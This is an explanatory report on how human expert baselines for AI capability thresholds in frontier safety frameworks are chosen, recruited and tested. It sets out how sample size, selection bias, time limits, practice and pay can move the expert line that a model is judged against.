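# Human expert baselines in AI capability thresholds: how they are built and how uncertain they are

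## What it means to set an AI threshold by human experts

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which abilities of its most advanced models could lead to mass harm, how it will test for them, and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI publishes a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily and revise them when they see fit; Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Such frameworks nonetheless served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

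A framework's core is a list of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must adopt stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model at High significantly adds to existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at Critical opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. When a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must tighten security around it and, before release, guard against misuse. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, and must halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

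Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, pairs each threshold with both the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and a more ambitious standard it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry standard unilaterally. The original policy was firmer and, as GovAI recounts, included a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic's safeguards were not ready for the next level.

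Whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold affects what users get. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the models' safety tests at release, treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI served two of them with classifiers that monitor answers as they are generated and can stop an unsafe one midway. The flagship's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI concedes that they can hinder harmless users.

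A raw test score alone doesn't show whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose a model correctly answers 62% of the questions on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That score could be unremarkable if any biology student gets 80%, but it might be alarming if people with twenty years of laboratory experience get 30%. Giving people the same questions provides a scale for interpreting the model's score.

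The frameworks compare AI with experts rather than with people in general mostly because they treat expertise as what an attacker needs to build a weapon. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. If a shortage of experts protects the public, an AI that can do the expert's part removes that protection, so a comparison with experts looks like the natural test. It is also practical, since researchers can give experts an exam in an afternoon but can't run a catastrophe as an experiment.

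Developers have begun to consider measures that don't rely on human performance. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade press article from December 2026, covered a proposal by OpenAI's leaders to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code, whereas another group could in principle repeat an expert baseline. A limit on exceeding human ability would still require experts to establish where human ability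 lies on the perplexity scale.

### From wording to verdict

Judging a model against a framework's threshold takes four steps: writing the threshold text, choosing an indicator test, setting a line based on expert performance, and making a decision about the model. The developer has room to choose at each step.

The threshold text is the sentence itself, in ordinary language. It relies on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", which no exam measures directly.

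An indicator test is a benchmark or task whose result the developer takes as evidence that a model is near or past the threshold. OpenAI says its evaluations indicate when a model "may have" reached a threshold, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not specify them. Anthropic used to name tests in advance but stopped in October 2024, on the grounds that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Its current policy says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Somebody who reads only a developer's framework therefore cannot find out which test, or which experts, a model will have to beat. That information appears in the system card, if at all.

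To set an expert line, the developer gives the indicator test to a group of people, called baseliners. Their measured performance as a group is the human baseline. The baseliners are a sample meant to represent a reference population, such as all virologists with a doctorate or all working penetration testers. The developer then takes one number from their scores as the expert line, such as the median or the score that only the best fifth exceeded. A model that scores above this line is usually said to have outperformed experts.

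People make the final decision, and they do not have to follow the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

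The standard of proof matters as much as the evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in its forthcoming model Astra, and it treated that as reason enough to act. A year earlier, it had treated GPT-5 as High in biology without what the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls "definitive evidence". Under a rule like this, uncertainty about the expert threshold is a reason to apply safeguards. If safeguards instead wait until someone has shown that the model is past the threshold, the same uncertainty leaves the model without them.

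Anthropic leaned towards the cautious rule in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy updates).

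### What the threshold texts ask for

The thresholds now in force refer to an expert's ability, a job, or the help a novice gets, and these three kinds require quite different baselines.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is the clearest case of one defined by an expert's ability. A model reaches it when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of such weapons. By Anthropic's account, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could then use the model for every step from design to deployment, where it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic puts that number in the hundreds in a footnote. The reference population is therefore a few hundred people worldwide, and a developer that wants a baseline has to find some of them, persuade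 them to take part, and test them on work that few would discuss openly.

OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology also mentions experts, but as the people the model helps. A model reaches the threshold if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. A model could score below every expert on an exam and still supply the one piece an expert was missing. Testing whether a model can help in this way would therefore require comparing experts who work with the model to experts who work without it, instead of comparing the model's scores to experts' scores.

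Some thresholds name an occupation. OpenAI reaches its High threshold for self-improvement when a model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. Anthropic's March 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could "fully automate entry-level AI research work". Under the current table, which drops that wording, a model reaches the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

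This move makes the threshold harder to measure against an expert baseline. A company can give a new hire and a model the same week-long task and compare the results. It cannot easily do so with its whole research staff, whose work includes deciding what to work on, debating it and changing course over months. Even for one engineer, a test of a few hours covers only a small part of the job. Measuring the pace of progress involves no baseliners and requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without AI help. Anthropic admits in the changelog of version 3.4 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and suggests that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible additions.

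Novice wordings set a threshold by how much a model helps people who are not experts. OpenAI classifies a model as High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that the assistance is measured against what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential.

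Some thresholds are defined by what a model can do, without comparing it to people. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks given only a high-level goal. OpenAI assessed Astra against this threshold using automated benchmarks and "expert-driven assessments". The experts evaluated the model and did not provide baseline scores to compare with its own.

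OpenAI's wording may change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, still using the April 2025 wording.

### The expert as a stand-in for the novice

Thresholds defined in terms of novices raise a difficulty that the other two kinds do not. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about what a person with basic training can do with the model's help, but the biology tests in OpenAI's system cards compare the model's answers with those of PhD scientists and include no novices.

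The reasoning for using an expert baseline is roughly that a novice who wants to make a known agent can read published protocols but has no one to ask when the procedure fails. A supervisor with a doctorate could give that advice, and so could a model that diagnoses failed experiments as well as such a supervisor. OpenAI's description of the biology category is consistent with this reasoning, since it lists access to expert knowledge and help with laboratory work among the things a model might expand.

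This argument is reasonable, but it depends on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that the adviser has to be as good as an expert. A novice starts from so little that an adviser well below the typical PhD might help a great deal. In that case the expert line is too high, and the model passes the real threshold before it reaches the line. The second assumption is that a novice can use good advice. He has to notice that something went wrong, describe it accurately, and carry out the correction by hand. If he cannot, a model may beat every PhD on the written test and add little in the laboratory, and the line is too low. Adding more experts to the baseline would not show whether either assumption holds. A direct test needs two groups of novices doing the same harmless laboratory work, one with the model and one with only the older tools. Such trials are slow and expensive compared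 with an exam, so the expert score is used instead.

### Chance and bias

Even when experts are the right people to measure, the measured baseline can differ from the true one. The true baseline is the number that would result if the entire reference population took the test under the conditions the threshold implies. Two kinds of error separate it from the baseline reported in a system card.

Testing only a few experts introduces chance error. Suppose the true threshold is an average expert score of 50%, and individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of five experts would have a standard error of 15/√5, or about 6.7 points, so roughly three in ten such groups would average below 43% or above 57%. A model that scores 53% is slightly better than the average expert, but it would fall short of a group that averaged 57% and beat a group that averaged 43% by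 ten points. With fifty experts, the standard error drops to about 2.1 points, and more than nine in ten groups would average within four points of the true threshold.

Bias comes from testing the wrong experts, or the right ones under the wrong conditions, and testing more people does not remove it. If the developer recruits fifty graduate students who average 40% where the reference population would average 50%, the threshold will reliably be near 40%. It will look more trustworthy than a threshold based on five experts from the reference population, but it is likely to be less accurate.

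Whether a baseline is too weak or too strong matters for safety. A weak baseline, from junior people or from experts who were rushed or had no reason to try hard, sets the threshold too low, so a model crosses it early. A model that scores 47% beats the graduate students although it is below the true line. A strong baseline, such as a 60% average from prize-winning specialists with unlimited time, makes a model cross late, so one that scores 57% still counts as below expert level. Crossing early costs money and annoys harmless users, but crossing late means that a developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards that its own framework calls for. A cautious developer might therefore choose a weak baseline on purpose. A weak baseline also makes it easier to claim in an announcement that a model "outperforms experts", while a company in a hurry to release without extra safeguards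 gains from a strong one.

Whether a group is a weak or strong baseline depends on the threshold's wording. Twenty biologists with ordinary PhDs may represent "biologists with PhDs" very well, but they are a weak baseline for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which refers to a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The test conditions also depend on the framework's wording, which may specify a date. OpenAI compares novices against a baseline of 2021 tools and its own researchers against their 2024 baseline. When Anthropic judges whether a team would otherwise need a world-leading specialist, its example of a comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A baseliner who uses a current chatbot during the test is a stronger expert than these frameworks describe, so a model would cross a threshold based on that person's score later than it should.

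## Deciding who counts as an expert and recruiting them

A team building a human baseline has to identify the reference population that the threshold's wording implies, write criteria for who belongs to it, choose a recruitment channel, and match each recruit to questions in their own speciality.

The wording of a threshold rarely settles who counts as an expert. For OpenAI's High threshold in biology, the relevant expert is whoever a novice would otherwise have asked for advice. That could be a virologist with a doctorate, or a technician without one who runs the procedure every week. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found it very helpful to agree the type of baseline in detail with the people who would use the results. They wanted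 to know beforehand whether those people would be worried if a model beat that baseline.

Inclusion criteria work best when an outsider can check them. A CV and a phone call can confirm that someone "has a doctorate in virology and has grown viruses in cell culture within the past three years", but "experienced virologist" is hard to check. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers not to test members of their own team, and the same caution applies to question writers. In a very small field, excluding question writers leaves noticeably fewer people to test. TIME, covering OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark of 160 science questions, quoted a researcher named Wang as saying that finding very specialised experts "gets really expensive, both in terms of time and cost". The paper that introduced the benchmark has no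 human baseline.

A team can recruit through its staff's contacts, university departments, professional societies, recruitment firms or online task marketplaces. Cowley and colleagues suggest filtering marketplace workers by how many tasks they have completed and how often clients accepted their work. These filters help a team find diligent people, but they don't show whether someone has ever cultured a virus. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer people and groups the institute has worked with for a long time, partly because some baseliners they paid per answer typed short, wrong answers to get to the next question.

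### What has counted as expertise

The most common criterion is a PhD, which is easy to verify. It shows that someone completed research on a narrow topic, but that research may have been done decades ago, and it may have been computational rather than laboratory work.

Developers therefore often also require a minimum amount of wet-lab experience, meaning hands-on work with cells, chemicals and other materials. For ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a set of 108 questions about what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure, OpenAI tested 19 PhD scientists with more than one year of this experience. Their median score was 42%. A doctorate in experimental biology usually takes several years of wet-lab work, so the one-year rule mainly excludes computational biologists and does not separate recent graduates from people with twenty years of practice.

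A stricter criterion is experience with the exact procedure being tested. OpenAI applied it to the people who wrote TroubleshootingBench, a later test. Each had a doctorate in a relevant discipline and transcribed procedures they had personally used, and the group wrote three questions about errors in each of the 52 procedures. Twelve independent PhD experts supplied the baseline, but OpenAI does not say that any of them had used those procedures. OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. This group is reasonable if the adviser a novice lacks is any biologist with a PhD, but probably too weak if the adviser is someone who has run the procedure, because the test covers knowledge that people pick up by doing the work.

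In cybersecurity, years of professional practice often replace degrees as the measure of expertise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines an apprentice as having one to three years of professional experience, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert at least ten, although AISI's summary of milestones puts the apprentice level at under one year. Each level describes the skill and experience a person would need to complete a task, and AISI then records how often models succeed. When AISI announced that a model had completed expert-level tasks for the first time in 2025, it was comparing the model with a judgement about what experts can do. Its chart shows no scores from experts who attempted the same tasks.

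Professional certificates are another way to identify experts in cybersecurity. The Offensive Security Certified Professional qualification requires candidates to break into a set of practice machines during an exam that lasts about a day. Such a certificate is evidence of skill rather than years of experience, but it only reflects skill at the time of the exam. Requiring one also excludes self-taught people who never took the exam, some of whom are among the best. Accepting either a certificate or public credit for finding security flaws would exclude fewer of them.

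### What the UK institute means by "PhD-level"

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the AISI report, published on 18 December 2025, as the institute's first public overview of two years of testing. One of the report's main findings is that models have far surpassed "PhD-level experts" in parts of chemistry and biology.

That finding comes mostly from two private sets of open-ended questions, one per subject, with more than 280 items each. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. AISI gives an expert score of 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The experts were PhD holders in relevant topics or "equivalent professionals", and AISI's example of an equivalent is someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy. AISI does not state how many people it tested in either the chemistry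 and biology section or the appendix.

In an earlier exercise, AISI (2024) put more than 600 questions to five public models and to people with PhDs or relevant work experience. Two experts answered each question in basic biology, and three answered each question in advanced chemistry and in laboratory automation. In advanced biology, eleven experts each answered a subset of the questions. The institute concluded that several models were on a par with PhD-level experts. With so few experts, their specialisms would have affected the result a good deal.

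Including policy professionals matters when many questions are about laboratory technique, because a small minority of less suitable baseliners can pull down the expert average. This might explain a discrepancy in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, where biology PhD holders score 40–50% on average but the accompanying chart uses 38%. AISI doesn't explain the difference. In a hypothetical group of eight PhD holders averaging 42% and two policy specialists averaging 22%, the overall average would be 38%.

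The choice between 38% and 50% as the baseline changes how impressive the models look. The best of them scored about 61% in biology. In relative terms, that is about 60% better than the 38% baseline, 45% better than a group averaging 42%, and 22% better than one averaging 50%. The models are ahead in all three cases, though "far surpassed" describes the first comparison better than the third.

For questions that include laboratory photographs, such as a picture of colonies in a dish, AISI compares good advice to what a novice could get from a PhD student in a relevant lab. The question sets normally required a PhD, which such a student does not yet have. But a student who works with cells every day may well give better advice on a contaminated culture than a policy specialist or a professor. "PhD-level" therefore covers people with quite different skills, and readers have to look up which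 skills a given score refers to.

### The virology baseline

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge of working with viruses. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover tasks such as isolating a virus, altering its genes and working out why an experiment failed. Test-takers must select every correct option. OpenAI used an easier version with a single correct option in earlier system cards, then switched to the harder one on SecureBio's recommendation.

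The GPT-5 system card gives two expert scores: OpenAI's figure of 22.1% for the "median domain expert", and 22.6% for "human experts, assigned individually tailored subsets" in a table of SecureBio's own results. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which might come from two versions of the test (OpenAI counts 350 questions and SecureBio later counts 322) or from reporting a median in one place and a mean in the other. The half-point difference doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-5, which scored 41.4% in SecureBio's run, but readers can't tell which statistic the expert baseline uses.

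In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unfinished, pre-release version of GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who took the test. SecureBio calls this the 100th percentile, but how much that means depends on how many experts there were. SecureBio also notes that experts often answered only some of the questions.

Giving each expert only the questions in their own speciality raises the expert baseline, often by a lot. Suppose a test has ten specialities with thirty questions each, and experts answer 35% of the questions in their own speciality correctly and 10% of the rest. The average expert score is 12.5% if everyone takes the whole test and 35% if each expert answers only the questions in their own speciality. A model that scores 25% in every speciality has twice the expert score in the first case and is ten points below it in the second.

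The appropriate baseline depends on the threshold. The 35% is the score for a panel of ten specialists who each handle their own part of the problem, while the 12.5% is for one specialist who has to handle all of it. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is about replacing scarce specialists, so the panel is the better comparison. For a novice who might at best know one helpful biologist, the 12.5% is arguably more appropriate. SecureBio's use of tailored subsets therefore sets a demanding baseline, which makes the large lead of recent models more convincing.

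Letting experts answer only the questions in their field creates a problem if the model is scored on the whole test. In an invented example, a test has 200 questions, half on cell culture and half on virus genetics, and each of ten experts answers the half they know.

| | Cell culture | Virus genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 8 | 2 |
| Average expert score | 55% | 40% |
| Model's score | 60% | 30% |

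The ten experts average 52%. The model scores 45% on all 200 questions, so it appears to be seven points below expert level. But most of the experts answered the half of the questions on which the model scores higher. If the developer scores the model on each expert's questions and averages the ten results, the model gets 54%, two points above the experts' average.

Scoring the model on the same subsets removes an unfair comparison, but the developer still has to decide how to weight the specialities. The 54% counts cell culture four times as heavily as genetics only because the developer found more cell-culture experts. With equal weights, the experts average 47.5% and the model 45%, so the model is behind again. If the threshold depends on a step that is mostly genetics, the genetics scores matter most, and there the model is ten points behind. A developer should choose the weights based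 on the threshold before seeing the scores, and publish the scores for each speciality.

The same caution applies to SecureBio's figures. The checkpoint scored 52.0% on all 322 questions, whereas the experts' 22.6% comes from the subsets they answered, so the difference of about 29 points compares scores on different sets of questions. A gap that large would probably remain if the checkpoint were scored on the same subsets, but a gap of five points might not.

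Very small subsets also make individual experts' scores unreliable. On World Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare biological knowledge, the checkpoint outscored everyone except one expert who had answered only two questions. Someone who knows the answers to 30% of such questions will get two out of two about 9% of the time, if answers are marked simply right or wrong. Giving experts only questions that match their speciality perfectly makes each answer more informative about that speciality, but individual scores mean little if each expert is left with only a handful of questions.

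### Who ends up in the sample

A baseline includes only people who met the criteria, heard about the project and agreed to take part. Each of these conditions can make the group differ from the reference population.

Recruiting through professional networks favours people who resemble the recruiters. A biosecurity team's contacts are likely to come from a few universities and to be more interested in AI than most biologists. They may also try harder because they know the person who asked them. AISI relies on long-standing relationships, which probably means that its experts answer more carefully but are less typical. The same applies to the software engineers whom METR, an AI evaluation organisation, times on programming tasks.

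Short contracts suit postdoctoral researchers between jobs, freelancers, doctoral students and retired scientists, but the head of a busy laboratory is unlikely to spend several days answering questions. Whether the absence of laboratory heads makes the measured baseline too low depends on the test. Many of them haven't done an experiment themselves for years and might do worse at troubleshooting than the postdocs they employ, but they would probably do better on questions about planning a research programme.

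Other experts cannot take part at all. Scientists in government biodefence laboratories may work under secrecy rules, and company scientists may have contracts that forbid outside work or sharing methods. These restrictions hardly affect a baseline for ordinary laboratory skills, but they matter much more for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, where the population is a few hundred people and an unknown share of them work in those places. SecureBio describes World Class Biology as a test of knowledge that only a handful of world-class experts have, so a strong baseline would need some of them to take part. The GPT-5 system card includes expert scores for three of SecureBio's question tests but not for this one.

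Testing only the experts who are available can bias a baseline enough to change whether a model exceeds it. Suppose 30% of virologists could accept a short contract and would average 30% on a test, while the other 70% would average 45%. The average for all virologists would be 40.5%. A developer that tests only the available group would get a baseline near 30%, and a model that scores 36% would exceed it despite scoring below the true average.

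One remedy is to recruit a few people from the hard-to-reach group, at a higher cost, and weight the two groups by their share of the population. With thirty available virologists, five hard-to-reach ones and a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, the weighted average has a standard error of slightly under five points, which is better than a bias of more than ten. The weighting requires a decent estimate of the two shares, perhaps from a professional society's membership records, and it can't correct for the absence of people who refuse or are barred.

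Selection continues after recruitment. People who find the questions humiliating may give up, which leaves the stronger participants and raises the baseline. Developers may also remove people who do not seem to be trying. Cowley and colleagues recommend this, using easy check questions to identify inattentive participants, but a screen for effort can easily remove people for low ability instead. Suppose ten experts score 10, 15, 30, 35, 35, 40, 40, 45, 50 and 50%, an average of 35%. If the developer decides that the bottom two weren't serious and drops them, the average rises to 40.6%, and a model that scores 38% goes from above the baseline to below it. The developer should write down the exclusion rule before anyone sees a score, and report the average with and without the excluded people.

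### The case for a convenience sample, and against it

A convenience sample is a group that a researcher tests because it is easy to reach. Most of the baselines described here probably use convenience samples to some degree, for good reasons.

Cost and time both limit which experts evaluators can recruit. Evaluators often have only a short time with a model before its release. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 checkpoints from 2 to 9 April, which was too short to find, contract and test specialists, so it needed a baseline that already existed. Testing a less ideal group that evaluators can assemble in a reasonable time is better than never testing the ideal one.

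Keeping the same group's scores also makes results comparable over time. If a developer found a better group of experts for each new model, a change in how models compare with experts could come from the models or from the experts. Even if a fixed baseline is always off by ten points, it still shows correctly how much one model improved on another. An old baseline may also suit frameworks that compare today's models with what people could do in 2021 or 2024, because its experts had no access to recent AI.

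A constant error in the expert baseline does affect when a model crosses it, which is what a threshold is meant to identify. In AISI's biology charts, models were 40% below the expert baseline in 2022, level with it at the beginning of 2024, and about 60% above it in 2025. The upward trend would look the same with any group of experts, so the error wouldn't matter to a researcher studying the speed of progress. But if the right baseline were 50% rather than 38%, and progress was steady, models would have crossed it between six and eleven months later. That delay would matter to a government deciding when to require safeguards.

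The strongest objection to convenience samples is that researchers can't know the size or direction of the error without testing at least some of the people who were hard to reach. This error matters more when the model's score is close to the expert baseline. Convenience sampling could have changed SecureBio's conclusion about the GPT-5.5 checkpoint only if virologists in general would score more than twice as high as the ones it tested, which is hard to believe. For a model within a few points of the baseline, ordinary differences in recruitment would be enough to change the conclusion.

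A developer could therefore use a convenience sample for routine tracking and spend its money on a smaller, carefully chosen group once a model nears the threshold. It would have to start recruiting the second group early, since the specialists it needs take the longest to find.

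## Setting the experts' time, tools and pay

Even a well-chosen expert can produce a misleading score, because people, like models, often perform below their ability on a test. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and scores depend heavily on it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents (models that work through a task on their own with software tools) could reproduce published machine-learning research from scratch. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% when it could stop as soon as it judged the work finished, and 24.4% when the researchers removed that option and prompted it to work in small steps. On *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write training tasks for AI models, the model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180, although the two runs also differed in other ways.

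Experts who are rushed, tired or indifferent to the result may score below their ability, as a weakly elicited model can. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, extends the idea of weak elicitation to human baselines. Before the first expert starts, a developer therefore has to decide how long each person gets, which websites and software they may use, whether they may use AI, how much they practise, how many attempts count and how to pay them. A developer that decides after seeing some scores can choose the conditions that produce the expert baseline it wants.

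The developer can give experts the conditions under which the model took the test, which makes the comparison fair, or the conditions of the work that the threshold describes, which makes the baseline more relevant to the danger. Cowley and colleagues build on a 2020 paper by Firestone that favours giving machines limits like those of humans, and humans limits like those of machines. This is difficult with frontier models, because a model doesn't get tired and an expert can't read a thousand pages in a minute.

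### Time and the number of attempts

Experts usually start slowly because they have to read and plan, while an agent may earn most of its score early, so the time limit can determine which of them scores higher. Suppose an agent reaches 25% in the first hour and never improves, while an expert reads for two hours and then gains two percentage points an hour. With an eight-hour limit, the expert finishes at 12%, about half the agent's score. With a 32-hour limit, the expert finishes at 60%, more than twice the agent's score. The expert overtakes the agent after 14.5 hours.

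METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering, most of which let test-takers score their solutions as they work. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the experts had a fixed eight hours and were told to get the highest score they could. Starace and colleagues recount that agents beat the humans over short periods but fell behind over longer ones. Whether the agents had reached expert level therefore depended on how many hours of work METR chose to compare.

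Starace and colleagues found the same crossover on longer work. PaperBench covers 20 papers from a 2024 conference and grades attempts to replicate them against detailed lists of requirements. The team recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and collected three independent attempts at each of four papers. The participants received nearly the same instructions as the agents and worked part-time over four weeks. In a 36-hour run, o1 led at first but gained little after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers with full-length attempts, the humans scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. With a 12-hour limit, the study would have found o1 ahead of the humans.

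The human score of 41.4% depends partly on the number of attempts, as well as on time. The team used the best of three human attempts on each paper but averaged three runs for o1. After the first week, only the leading participant continued. If scores vary between participants with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three people would on average score about 8.5 points above the typical one, which would explain more than half of the 14.8-point lead over o1. The typical participant would still be ahead of o1.

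To compare a model with experts fairly, a developer should score both the same way, either by averaging each side's results or by taking each side's best. Using the best result might be justified for a threshold, because an attacker can also try several times and keep what works. An expert who repeats a task remembers the first try, so repeated human attempts have to come from different people.

The crossover has since moved, at least on some kinds of work. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn, who both worked on PaperBench, compared models with 24 experts on eight AI research tasks. Experts and models had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on a single chip and 120 hours by the clock. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempt per task with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). When the researchers recalculated the results for shorter computing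 budgets, this advantage stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 hours up. They saw no clear evidence that a longer budget would put the experts ahead.

The o1 model, by contrast, did so badly that the experts needed only an estimated 7% of its computing time, or less than three hours, to match its final score. So a developer testing Opus 5.5 on these tasks would reach the same verdict with a 10-hour budget as with a 40-hour one. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the tasks' fast, clean feedback may make the models look better than they are. The time budget could still change the verdict on projects where a researcher waits weeks to learn whether an idea worked.

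Giving experts and models the same number of hours ignores the difference in what those hours cost. An expert attempt on TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, while an Opus 5.5 run cost $282. The median expert worked for 67 hours, but $282 would pay for only about two hours and twenty minutes, so cutting the experts' budget to match the model's would leave them time to do little more than read the task. Raising the model's budget to $9,123 instead would probably increase its lead.

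The threshold's wording can help set the expert's time limit. If the expert stands in for an adviser whom a novice could ask about a failed experiment, a few minutes per question may be realistic. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team with long-term access to a specialist, so the expert should have days rather than an afternoon.

Short time limits can also make a test measure speed rather than knowledge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) encouraged online participants to spend at most ten minutes on a question, but gave them one hour for up to 17 questions, an average of about three and a half minutes each for anyone who answered them all. That may be enough for general questions, but a virologist working out why a culture died would need longer.

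If too many people run out of time in a pilot, the time limit is too tight. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people tried to reproduce the computational results of scientific papers, and a fifth of the attempts without AI ran out of time. Counting such attempts as failures lowers the expert baseline. If half of them would have succeeded with more time, the experts' true success rate is ten percentage points higher than the measured one.

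### Practice and fatigue

Experts need to learn how a test works before their scores reflect their expertise. On TasteVal, each expert described experiments in writing to an AI coder, and a monitoring program rejected proposals that were unclear or broke the rules. It rejected about 5.6 proposals per expert run and 0.5 per Opus 5.5 run. Most of the rejected human proposals left out necessary details. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten, which suggests that the experts were learning what the format required. Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard this as clear evidence that the format held the experts back, since a rejected proposal used no computing time. But the same learning period would take up most of a one-hour test.

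A practice session on questions that don't count removes this handicap, and developers have usually done the equivalent for a model by adjusting prompts on practice tasks. TasteVal went further and paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Models are trained on much of the literature, so the reading period narrowed the gap in background knowledge.

It is harder to decide how familiar an expert should be with the particular material. METR compared the maintainers of one of its own code repositories with programmers it had hired, on the same requests for changes. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. In one case a maintainer took 5 minutes and a hired programmer took 81. Some of the hired programmers had to ask what one of the project's tools was.

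One reason to use hired programmers as the baseline is that they, like the model, are seeing the code for the first time. Another is that in METR's small sample, the models' success rates roughly fitted the hired programmers' times. But a threshold about replacing a company's research staff concerns people who know their own code. A model could equal a newcomer on every task and still be far slower or less reliable than the employee it is supposed to replace.

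Fatigue affects only the human participants. The questionnaire for *AwarenessBench* (2026), which compares people and models on a range of mental abilities, takes 3 to 5 hours and doesn't save progress automatically, so participants have to finish a section before taking a break. After four hours, someone may answer the last section badly because they are tired, not because they know less about it. Unless the threshold depends on stamina, a developer can split the test over several days. Cowley and colleagues also recommend giving each participant the questions in a random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones.

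### Pay

Each way of paying experts encourages some behaviour other than giving the best possible answer. Payment per answer rewards speed, and it led some of the UK institute's baseliners to give short, wrong answers. Hourly pay rewards slowness, an objection critics have raised to METR's measurements of working time. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biological tasks relevant to biosecurity, paid baseliners when they completed each challenge, gave them up to five hours, and told them that the time they reported wouldn't change their pay. That removes the reason to misreport time, but someone who finishes in one hour still earns five times as much per hour as someone who takes five. The organisers reviewed the work at each milestone before letting a baseliner continue, which somewhat limits carelessness.

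Paying experts for correct answers rewards what the developer wants to measure. It also resembles the way developers reward models for correct results during training. In their usual work, experts rarely earn a bonus for each correct piece of advice, but they have a reputation to protect. A bonus can replace some of that motivation when they answer questions anonymously.

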